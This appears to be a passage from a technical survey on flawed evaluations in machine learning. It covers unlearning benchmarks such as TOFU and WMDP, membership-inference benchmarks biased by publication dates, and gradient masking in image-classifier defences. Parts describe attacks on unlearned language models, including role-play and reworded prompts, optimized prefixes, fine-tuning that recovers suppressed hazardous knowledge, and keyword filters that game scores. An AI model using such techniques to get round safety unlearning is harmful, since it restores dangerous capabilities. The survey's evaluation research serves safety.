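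Forget quality also depends on whether it is calculated with paraphrased or original answers. Cho and colleagues ran gradient ascent (training in reverse) on the 1% split. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on their logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect match, yet the model still recited original answers word for word. The paraphrases had become about as unlikely as they were for the retrained model, but the original answers had not. When the score was calculated with the original answers, it dropped to −31.05. Even −5.03 is a clear failure, but a reader comparing methods by their scores would see a large improvement where almost nothing had changed.

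Forget quality covers only a fixed set of answers to the original question, but an attacker can also reword the question. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared forgetting on ordinary questions with what attack prompts could recover on the 1% split. The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and eight sets of attack prompts that included role-play and rephrased questions. A language model scored how much each response revealed, with 0.2 as the threshold for a leak. A small manual audit found two wrong answers that scored above the threshold and one correct disclosure that scored below it, at 0.190. The study left out stronger attacks such as automated prompt search, so a model that withstood all eight sets could still leak. For one unlearning method, forget quality also varied substantially between splits, so a good score on one split may not carry over to another.

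### Scores without a retrained model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, point to two papers from 2025 that use the TOFU benchmark without its reference, the retrained model, and judge forgetting by whether the answer has disappeared. A common measure of this is ROUGE-L, which scores how much of the original answer's wording appears in the model's response, so lower values count as better forgetting.

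This is a fairly pure case of naming drift, because "performance on TOFU" used to mean similarity to a retrained model. The change also means that a flat refusal scores better than a retrained model, which is what an unlearned model is supposed to resemble. A retrained model would probably begin "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a" before guessing wrong, so it would still share some words with the original answer, while a refusal shares almost none.

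A response can also leak information despite a low score. An example in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) asks which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the response still contained the key word, "English". Without a retrained model for comparison, it is hard to be sure this is a leak, because "English" is a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar author.

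Not everyone has dropped the reference. *TULIP* (2026) and *Temper-Then-Tilt* both compute forget quality against a retrained model. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark built from books and news articles, also keeps one in its privacy-leakage score. It runs a membership inference attack on both models and compares how well the attack separates forgotten texts from texts that neither model has seen:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

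If the attack reaches an AUC of 0.5 on the retrained model and 0.7 on the unlearned one, the score is 0.4. If it reaches only 0.3 on the unlearned model, the score is −0.4, because the forgotten texts now stand out as unusually unfamiliar. The best score is zero, so a method can't improve its score by overshooting. The score is only as reliable as the attack, and *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack's results can vary widely between random samples of the data. MUSE also scores verbatim and factual recall, and Yoon and colleagues note that lower ROUGE-L again counts as success for both.

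### WMDP and hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure and reduce the malicious use of language models. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A model that guesses will get about 25% of them right.

Researchers typically run an unlearning method on the biology papers and GitHub passages that come with the benchmark, then ask the questions again. They report that the model has unlearned the hazardous knowledge if its accuracy falls toward 25% but holds steady on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best-known method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward random values. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, it lowered accuracy from 63.7%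 to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

These effects are large, but they show that the knowledge was suppressed, not that it was removed. Nobody has identified the training documents that gave the model its hazardous knowledge, so there is no exact forget set and no model retrained without it for comparison. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the texts used for unlearning may not even have been in the training data.

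The 25% target can't replace a reference model, because a model that had never read a paper on dangerous pathogens might still rule out some options from general biology and do better than chance. A model can also score 25% while still holding the information, if unlearning has only disrupted its ability to use it on this kind of question. RMU seems to suppress the subject quite broadly, since it also cut accuracy on MMLU's college-level virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%. Several groups have found that, after a little further training, unlearned models regain much of what they seemed to have lost.

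Suppressing the knowledge may be enough if people can reach a company's model only through a website. But a low WMDP score shows only that the model answers these questions badly, while "unlearned" suggests that the knowledge is gone. The difference matters most when a company releases a model's weights, because users can then train it further.

Li and colleagues warned that relying on the WMDP benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues quote this warning and cite four papers that relied on WMDP alone. Researchers still rank unlearning methods by how far WMDP accuracy falls. For example, in November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported that its method had lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two models, and used this as evidence that its method forgets better.

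### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues showed in 2024 that these results are easy to undermine. They assumed the weakest attacker they could reasonably justify, a harmless user who asks ordinary questions in English.

The first experiment combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author, Nikolai Abilov, and one about an author the model should remember, Adwoa Ampomah. The retrained model got Abilov wrong and Ampomah right, as it should. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognize questions about forgotten material, let the prompt through, and its model named both authors correctly. Both methods had looked good when the questions were asked separately.

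For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology texts used for unlearning. The original model generally did slightly better after the change, while the accuracy of the model that had gone through RMU fell by about 28 percentage points to near chance. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, because the same model could answer the questions before the change, and it seems instead to have learned to fail when certain words appear.

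They also "solved" TOFU with a filter that replaces an answer with a refusal whenever the question or answer contains the full name of an author the model was supposed to forget. The filter caught every question about these authors on the two smaller splits and 99.7% on the largest, and it changed no other answers, but the underlying model had forgotten nothing. Refusals don't match a retrained model's answers, so the filter works only if evaluators no longer compare outputs with that model's.

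ECO's results on WMDP had a similar explanation. The testing software began each question with a phrase that named its topic. Topic names in the harmless set generally contained the word "college" and those in the hazardous set did not, so the classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

### Tests that may teach the answers

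The evidence against unlearning has problems too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), who include three of TOFU's creators, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of the stronger tests put new information into the model. If the answers return after an evaluator trains the model further or adds a specially optimized prompt, they may have come from the test.

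In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. Microsoft released this small model before TOFU existed, so its original training data could not have included the authors. Because the authors are unrelated, the fine-tuning should not have helped, but accuracy rose significantly, which means the questions share patterns a model can exploit. An evaluator who fine-tuned an unlearned model in the same way could easily mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

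They begin their argument about prompts by calculating how much information a prefix can carry. An earlier team had found a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Specifying that many right answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, since each choice among four options takes two bits. A 100-token prefix from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain the answers.

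The calculation shows only that the prefix had room for the answers. The earlier team had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have picked up the answers to a thousand others unless they came from a model used in the optimization. To test a version of this, Feng and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, optimized a prefix on that copy with seven questions, and then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had made it unlearn anything. The prefix may have supplied facts or only made the model better at picking answer letters.

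Another of their results favors the second explanation. With an optimized prefix, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when it chose a letter from A to D, but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer in its own words. An evaluator could cite the first figure as evidence that unlearning had failed, or the second as evidence that it had worked. In a separate test for memorized text, one method looked better or worse than no unlearning at all, depending on the answer format.

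Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. They tried only a few methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that these flaws exist, but not how often they change a result. A model retrained without the answers would settle many of the doubtful cases. If the same prefix or extra training brings out the answers in that model too, the test is at fault. TOFU allows this check, but WMDP doesn't come with a retrained model.

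### A comparison of 20 metrics

Given these problems, it is worth asking which forgetting score an evaluator should trust. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 20 of them on a small Llama model and TOFU's 10% split. They judged each metric in two ways:

- Faithfulness is how well the metric separates 30 models trained on the forgotten authors from 30 models that never saw them. A score of 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect.
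- Robustness is how stable the metric stays when they compress the model by storing its weights less precisely, or train it a little further. In the second case, they check whether the score changes by the same amount as it does for a retrained model.

For robustness, they drew on 150 unlearned models from eight methods and counted only those that were still useful and that the metric being tested classed as unlearned. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low.

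| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.456 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| Min-K membership attack | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| The same attack, scaled against a retrained model | 0.891 | 0.704 | 0.786 |
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs in order to complete it) | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Unlearning depth score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |

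The truth ratio is excellent for detecting whether a model was ever trained on the forgotten authors, but it is weaker after unlearning. Although compressing the model barely changes the ratio, it scores only 0.234 for stability under further training, so a model that looks like the retrained one today may not behave like it after a small update. ROUGE, which researchers usually choose when they drop the reference, does worse on both counts.

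Scaling the membership attack against a retrained model, much as MUSE does, raised its overall score only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.786. Comparison with a retrained model makes a score easier to interpret, but it apparently can't make up for a weak attack.

Lee and colleagues designed the winning metric, the unlearning depth score, themselves. To compute it, they copy internal activations from the retrained model into the original one and measure how much less likely the forgotten answer becomes. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model and compare the two drops. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model. Lee and colleagues also changed an earlier formula for robustness so that it penalizes a score for moving in either direction. They sensibly reason that compression can lower ROUGE simply by making a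 model write badly. Still, choosing both the metrics to compare and the criteria for judging them gives a team some advantage, and other researchers would need to repeat the comparison on larger models and other data. The new score also needs a retrained model, so it doesn't directly help with WMDP.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

In 2026 two groups argued that the field's central word has come to cover different things, and they proposed nearly opposite remedies.

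Yoon and colleagues would use "machine unlearning" only for the older aim of matching a model retrained without specified examples. They would give other goals names such as suppression, refusal or editing, and they class WMDP as a test of "capability suppression".

The looser sense of forgetting leaves out skills that a model gained from the data. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company later makes the model refuse every problem from that data set, the model will pass a benchmark that tests only for missing answers, but it can still use the skill it gained to solve new problems. The strict definition requires the model to lose that skill, to the extent that a model retrained without the data would lack it.

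Triantafillou and colleagues, most of them at Google, start from the difference between training and learning. Training fits a model to a finite set of examples, while learning carries over to new ones. They therefore call the removal of particular examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior, given some examples of it. If *D* is the training data, *S* the forget set and *S*-full every example of the concept in *D*, the two aims are

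untraining: match a model trained on *D* without *S*

unlearning: match a model trained on *D* without *S*-full

Suppose the forget set holds 100 of a company's 5,000 photographs of trucks. Untraining those 100 should hardly change the model, because it can still learn about trucks from the other 4,900. Unlearning trucks should leave it no better at recognizing them than a model trained without any photographs of trucks.

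| Goal | Name preferred by Yoon and colleagues | Name preferred by Triantafillou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of one person's records | Unlearning | Untraining |
| Remove a dangerous concept | Suppression or a similar term | Unlearning |

The choice of name affects which test makes sense. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that a membership inference attack on the forget set is the wrong test for removing a concept. The attack might find no trace of the 100 photographs in a model that still recognizes every truck. Low accuracy on the forget set is also the wrong test for untraining, since a model retrained without those examples may still get them right.

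There is also a good case for using "unlearning" broadly. In everyday speech, making a model unlearn something means making it forget, wherever the knowledge came from. For bioweapons, the model's capability matters far more than its source in the training data. A strict definition, which uses a model retrained without the deleted data as the reference, could give the wrong result. If the same instructions appear elsewhere in the data, the retrained model will still repeat them, which satisfies a deletion request but fails as a safety measure. Retraining a frontier model is also impractical, so almost nobody may be able to check whether a model meets the strict definition.

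Yoon and colleagues accept most of these points about the goals but reject the conclusion about the word. They think a guarantee that is hard to verify is still a different guarantee, and that researchers who can't retrain should name the substitute they used. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", if each qualifier also determined what counts as evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with such labels, because "data unlearning" could refer to what a researcher feeds into the method or to what the model loses, and these can differ.

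A low WMDP score would not prove unlearning under either proposal. Triantafillou and colleagues apply the word "unlearning" to the kind of problem that WMDP poses, but their definition requires a model to match one that never trained on the concept, whereas WMDP compares a model only with chance. They also admit that their definition doesn't cover some abilities. For example, an image model may learn to detect edges from so many different examples that no natural subset of the data could be left out to train a reference model.

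## Membership tests on language models that detect publication dates

Companies rarely disclose which texts they used to train their language models. Authors who suspect that a company copied their books, and researchers who suspect that a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark, have turned to membership inference attacks to find out. Before they can trust an attack, they have to try it on texts that they already know were or were not in the training data. With an image classifier, a researcher can set aside a random half of the data before training. Outsiders studying a finished language model usually have no such half, so they have to collect texts that the model was not trained on afterwards.

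### How WikiMIA chooses its texts

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith et al., 2023) uses dates to label pages as members or non-members of a model's training data. Its benchmark, WikiMIA, has 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 or later. Many models released between those dates trained on Wikipedia, so the old pages count as members. The new pages can't be in those models' training data because they describe events that happened after the models were released. Anyone can update the benchmark for a newer model by collecting newer pages.

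The coin-flip game takes both examples from the same source, but WikiMIA does not. A page from 2014 and one from 2023 mention different people and events. A model that finished training in 2022 will probably assign the newer page a lower probability than an old page, even one it wasn't trained on. An attack that relies on this probability can then seem to detect membership when it is detecting age.

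Shi and colleagues introduced one such attack, Min-K% Prob, along with the benchmark. It averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens that were least probable under the model, on the theory that unseen text contains a few very improbable words. Its average AUC on WikiMIA was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss attack. But an older model also assigns a very low probability to the name of someone who became famous in 2023, so the score may partly reflect when the text was written.

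In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of dates by changing only the non-members, the texts the model wasn't trained on. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, has an official held-out set. On the largest model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.579 when both groups of Wikipedia texts came from the Pile. When they replaced the held-out texts with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC rose to 0.796. Only 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in the new articles also appeared in the training data, compared with over 30% for the held-out texts. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the exact conditions of earlier studies, so they left open whether dates explained all of the high scores in those studies.

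### A rule that looks only for years

Consider a rule that finds every year in a text and answers "member" if the latest one is before 2023. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) prints some of WikiMIA's texts, including these four:

| Subject | Latest year in the text | Answer from the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military offensive in the Congo | 2014 | Member | Member |
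| Meetings between Chinese and Taiwanese officials | 2014 | Member | Member |
| The 95th Academy Awards | 2023 | Non-member | Non-member |
| The Kids' Choice Awards | 2023 | Non-member | Non-member |

The rule gets all four right without using a model. It would fail on an excerpt from a new page that mentioned only older years, such as the opening of an election article that begins with the previous election's result.

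Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran a similar rule on the whole benchmark in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Without querying a model, the rule identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published attack, which did query a model, had identified 43.2%.

Deleting the years leaves other clues to a text's age, such as names and events. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) deleted the years and found that the AUC of Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, while the AUC of the paper's own attack fell only from 0.96 to 0.84. The smaller drop suggests that this attack depends less on explicit dates, but even the 0.84 may partly reflect age.

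### Eight data sets and attacks that ignore the model

Das and colleagues call an attack "blind" if it never queries the model. Besides the date rule, they used a classifier that counts the words in a text and a search for short phrases that are much more common among members. They trained these on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. On each of the eight data sets they examined, a blind attack beat the best published result. In the table, TPR is the true-positive rate at the false-positive rate shown.

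| Data set | How members and non-members differ | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Event pages from before 2017 or after 2022 | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 memorized, or books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles from before March 2020 or after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
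| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 or from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all years against one month | Papers from before March 2023 or from that month | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February or March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions in English, or translated into it | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books that joined an online library before or after February 2019 | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

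A text can reveal its age without stating a date. For the arXiv papers from all years, Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives. Clues in the text can also distinguish papers written only a month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a formatting label for a conference with a March deadline.

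The Gutenberg data set controls for age, since all its books first appeared between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg at some point changed the ending of certain links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Clues like this helped the blind attack find more than half of the members. When it could use only the text of the books, it still found 16.6% of them. In LAION-MI, the software that translated the non-members' captions never produces certain characters, so a caption with a non-breaking space was almost certainly a member.

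Some of these wins are very narrow, and the comparison is not entirely fair. The blind classifiers learned from labeled examples of both groups, which attacks such as Min-K% Prob don't need. Duan and colleagues had also built the two "Temporal" sets deliberately, to show the effect of a gap in dates. But a blind attack can expose a flaw in a benchmark without winning, because on a sound benchmark it would score no better than chance. If it scores much better, a high score for any other attack is poor evidence that a model leaks, since the benchmark can't show whether that attack is picking up real traces of training.

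This mistake usually exaggerates the evidence of a leak, whereas MIA-efficacy can hide one. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They chose a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT had memorized and 50 books from 2023, then applied it to excerpts from 100 books in Books3, an older collection. For nearly 90% of these books, the attack flagged more than half of the excerpts. GPT-3 may well have been trained on them, but a threshold that separates old books from new ones would flag most of them either way. An overrated attack can also falsely reassure a company that uses it to check its own model.

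### Why an attack can't prove that a company used a text

Better benchmarks would not be enough to settle a lawsuit, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on her text. She has to show that the attack would rarely accuse an innocent company:

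false-positive rate = P(the attack says "member" | the company trained the model without the text)

To measure how often a membership attack would wrongly flag her text as training data, a writer would have to train the same model many times without that text and count how often the attack flags it. She can't do this because she lacks the company's data and the money. She can run the attack on other texts that the existing model never saw, but that measures the false positive rate for those texts instead of hers.

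Suppose models trained without an author's text have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance events in training. On every other unseen text, their loss is always 1. The attack flags a text as training data whenever the loss is below 0.5. If the author tests the attack on other unseen texts, she will find no errors, although the true false-positive rate for her own text is 50%.

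Zhang and colleagues also reject several attempts to find a better comparison. A writer checking whether a model was trained on her article could compare texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. These groups are more alike, but she can only test texts from that short period, and the company may have collected their source much earlier, in which case none of them were in the training data. She could instead compare her published article with unpublished drafts, but the final version is probably more polished, and a model might assign it a higher probability for that reason.

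A membership test can fail even when the choice between drafts was random, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A company then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps the reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages. Its model will still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", so the attack will falsely indicate that the model was trained on the books.

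This sets a high standard of proof, and a court might accept less. The argument also doesn't apply to laboratory studies in which researchers train the models themselves, because they can measure the false-positive rate directly. But the rate for their own models and data may be quite different from the rate for a commercial chatbot.

### Planting random strings

An owner can avoid the problem by planting something random in a text before publishing it. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the site later suspects a company, it can check how likely the model finds the real number compared with other possible numbers. A model that never trained on the article has no reason to favor the real one, so the chance that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is limited:

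false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

If the real number ranks in the top 1,000 of a billion possible numbers, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million, and nobody has to retrain the model to show it. Researchers call such strings canaries, like the images Aerni and colleagues planted to test privacy defenses. The string should be meaningless and preferably hidden from readers, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks, which use a secret random key to influence word choice throughout a text, and attacks that make a model reproduce long passages word for word.

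Canaries can't help authors who published without them. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) partly solves this by using random strings that many texts already contain, such as shortened web links and cryptographic hashes (codes computed from a file's contents). A researcher can generate any number of new strings in the same format for comparison. But a popular link may appear on many pages, so a model may recognize it without having trained on the page in question.

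### Testing a whole collection

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts. It combines 52 membership attacks, many of them overlapping, and checks whether the model shows more signs of training on the suspect collection than on a second collection that the owner has kept private. Many weak signals can add up to a strong one, but only if both collections come from the same source.

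That condition is hard to meet. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tried the method on blog posts and found that ordinary differences in topic between the two collections led to false accusations. A dishonest author could cause one deliberately by supplying a mismatched collection. The paper proposes generating the second collection with a language model instead. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this idea on sets about the size of a typical benchmark, and in one experiment the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases. Differences between real and generated text hid the traces of training, so the test missed nearly all the sets that the model had trained on. The generator produced much closer matches when it had much more text to learn from.

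Another option is to measure the mismatch and allow for it. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that make predictions from tables of data. It ran the whole procedure on the suspect model and on a control model that had trained on none of the data sets in question. Any success against the control must come from differences between the data sets.

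For one model, the audit had an AUC of 0.99, but the control had 0.69, so only about 0.3 of the score was evidence of training. For another, a version of the audit had an AUC of 0.675 and the control had 0.686, so the score was not evidence of a leak. The subtraction is only approximate, since the audited model and the control model may respond differently to the same differences in the data. These audits also assumed an insider who already knew whether many other data sets had been used in training. For an outsider, the AUC on the first model was 0.65, compared with 0.44 for the control.

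### Results on properly matched texts

Das and colleagues recommend studying models whose developers split the data at random before training. Duan and colleagues found AUCs below 0.6 on the Pile's official split for every type of text except computer code. They think the scores are low partly because the models train on most texts only about once, among a huge number of others, and partly because ordinary texts share so many phrases.

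Even a random split can become biased if researchers filter only one side of it. MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released, removes non-members that overlap too much with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that this makes the two groups different again, and that an earlier team's word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some splits. Their own benchmark takes a model saved partway through training and counts the texts it had already been trained on as members and the texts still to come as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the texts, the two groups should differ only by chance. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on the Pile, and six published attacks did no better on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

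The latest results are less uniform. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members of the training data for OLMo 2, a fully open family of models, by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50. The 15 attacks that needed no labeled examples averaged 0.58, and the best of them had 0.68. It was also one of the simplest, since it only compares the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary software can compress that text. The attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 did much better on some types of text than on others:

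| Type of text | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems with step-by-step solutions | 0.90 |
| Grade-school math problems from an earlier training stage | 0.88 |
| Web pages | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

These tests may therefore be useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model has seen a math benchmark, but they do no better than chance at telling whether it has seen a particular academic paper. Some of the scores may still be too high, because the benchmark keeps only non-members that share few long phrases with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that a similar filter raised one attack's AUC on computer code from 0.69 to 0.91. A blind classifier can't rule out this effect, because it has no access to the training data.

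*OLMo-Detect* also shows that a mismatch doesn't always make an attack look better. When the researchers replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss attack and fell by 0.31 for the compression attack, so a flawed benchmark can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

Most of these attacks are weak, so their low scores on matched texts do not prove that language models leak little. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used LiRA, the per-example attack from the work on image classifiers, with many reference models trained on random halves of a set of web texts. It found that strong attacks can succeed against pretrained language models. Their success is limited, with an AUC below 0.7 according to *Stop using Conventional Metrics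 to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026). Wang and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because it requires too much computation.

### Date splits in newer benchmarks

Several newer benchmarks have the same flaw as WikiMIA. *MIA-Tuner* (2024) updated WikiMIA by moving the cutoff for non-members to March 2024, but still took the members from before 2017, which widened the gap in dates between the two groups. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) tested this version, WikiMIA-24, and found that a blind classifier had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.998 for the best published attack. It also found severe mismatches between members and non-members in most of the recent image benchmarks. On a variant called WikiMIA-hard, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.577 and the best attack had 0.640, so this variant may measure some real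 membership signal.

Of the eight earlier benchmarks that *OLMo-Detect* lists, four separate members from non-members by date. Only one explicitly matches the two groups, and it does so by meaning, although most attacks respond to exact wording. Researchers still report scores on the original WikiMIA. *PDR* (2026) tests its method on WikiMIA and MIMIR, which it describes as two commonly used benchmarks. It considers MIMIR harder because members and non-members come from the same source.

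## Robust accuracy of image classifiers measured with weak attacks

A membership attack can score well on a flawed benchmark without detecting any trace of training. Research on image classifiers more often has the opposite problem, where an attack fails because it is weak and researchers credit the model with robustness.

These attacks make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they agree beforehand on how large the alteration may be. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

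### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every alteration within the limit:

robust accuracy = average over images of [ min over allowed δ of 1(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*) ]

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and δ is an alteration to the image. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single alteration that makes the classifier wrong reduces the image's score to 0.

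Nobody can try every alteration. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so the number of possible images can have about 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2020) that an exact calculation is generally infeasible even with more efficient methods. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The attack may miss a harmful alteration, but it can't find one that doesn't exist, so the measured accuracy is never lower than the true one.

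If an attack leaves a classifier with 60 correct answers out of 100, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be zero. Papers usually still report the 60% as "robust accuracy". A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound, though often a very low one.

### How a defence can hide its errors

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's loss would change if each color value rose or fell a little. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one calculation:

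*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

It moves every color value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss *L*. "Proj" then brings back any value that has gone past the limit.

Some defences stop this attack by making the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. The harmful alterations still exist, but the attack can't use the gradient to find them.

Multiplying a classifier's scores by a large constant can make projected gradient descent (PGD) fail without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", with no other serious candidates, which works out to a 95% probability of a cat. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises that probability to 1 − e⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks with the probability left over for the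 other classes, so it becomes zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published model. The model's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and still 79.67% under even the paper's improved version of PGD with the usual loss. Running the attack from five starting points, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs, lowered accuracy to 44.50%.

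Gradient masking was common in early work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single year of the International Conference on Learning Representations that supposedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly.

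The new attacks recovered usable gradients. When a defence included a step without one, such as rounding, the researchers ran that step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

| Defence | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
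| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (shifts an image toward more typical ones before classifying it) | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples. By itself, it gave about 50% robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit as thermometer encoding, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. It was one of only two defences in the study that were as robust as claimed.

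Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's internals work better than attacks with it.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the alteration.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A looser limit doesn't help the attacker.

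The thermometer paper's own results included one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%.

The list came with a warning that its five signs might not cover every case, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend of treating them as a sufficient test. A defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients.

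### "Adaptive" attacks that had not adapted

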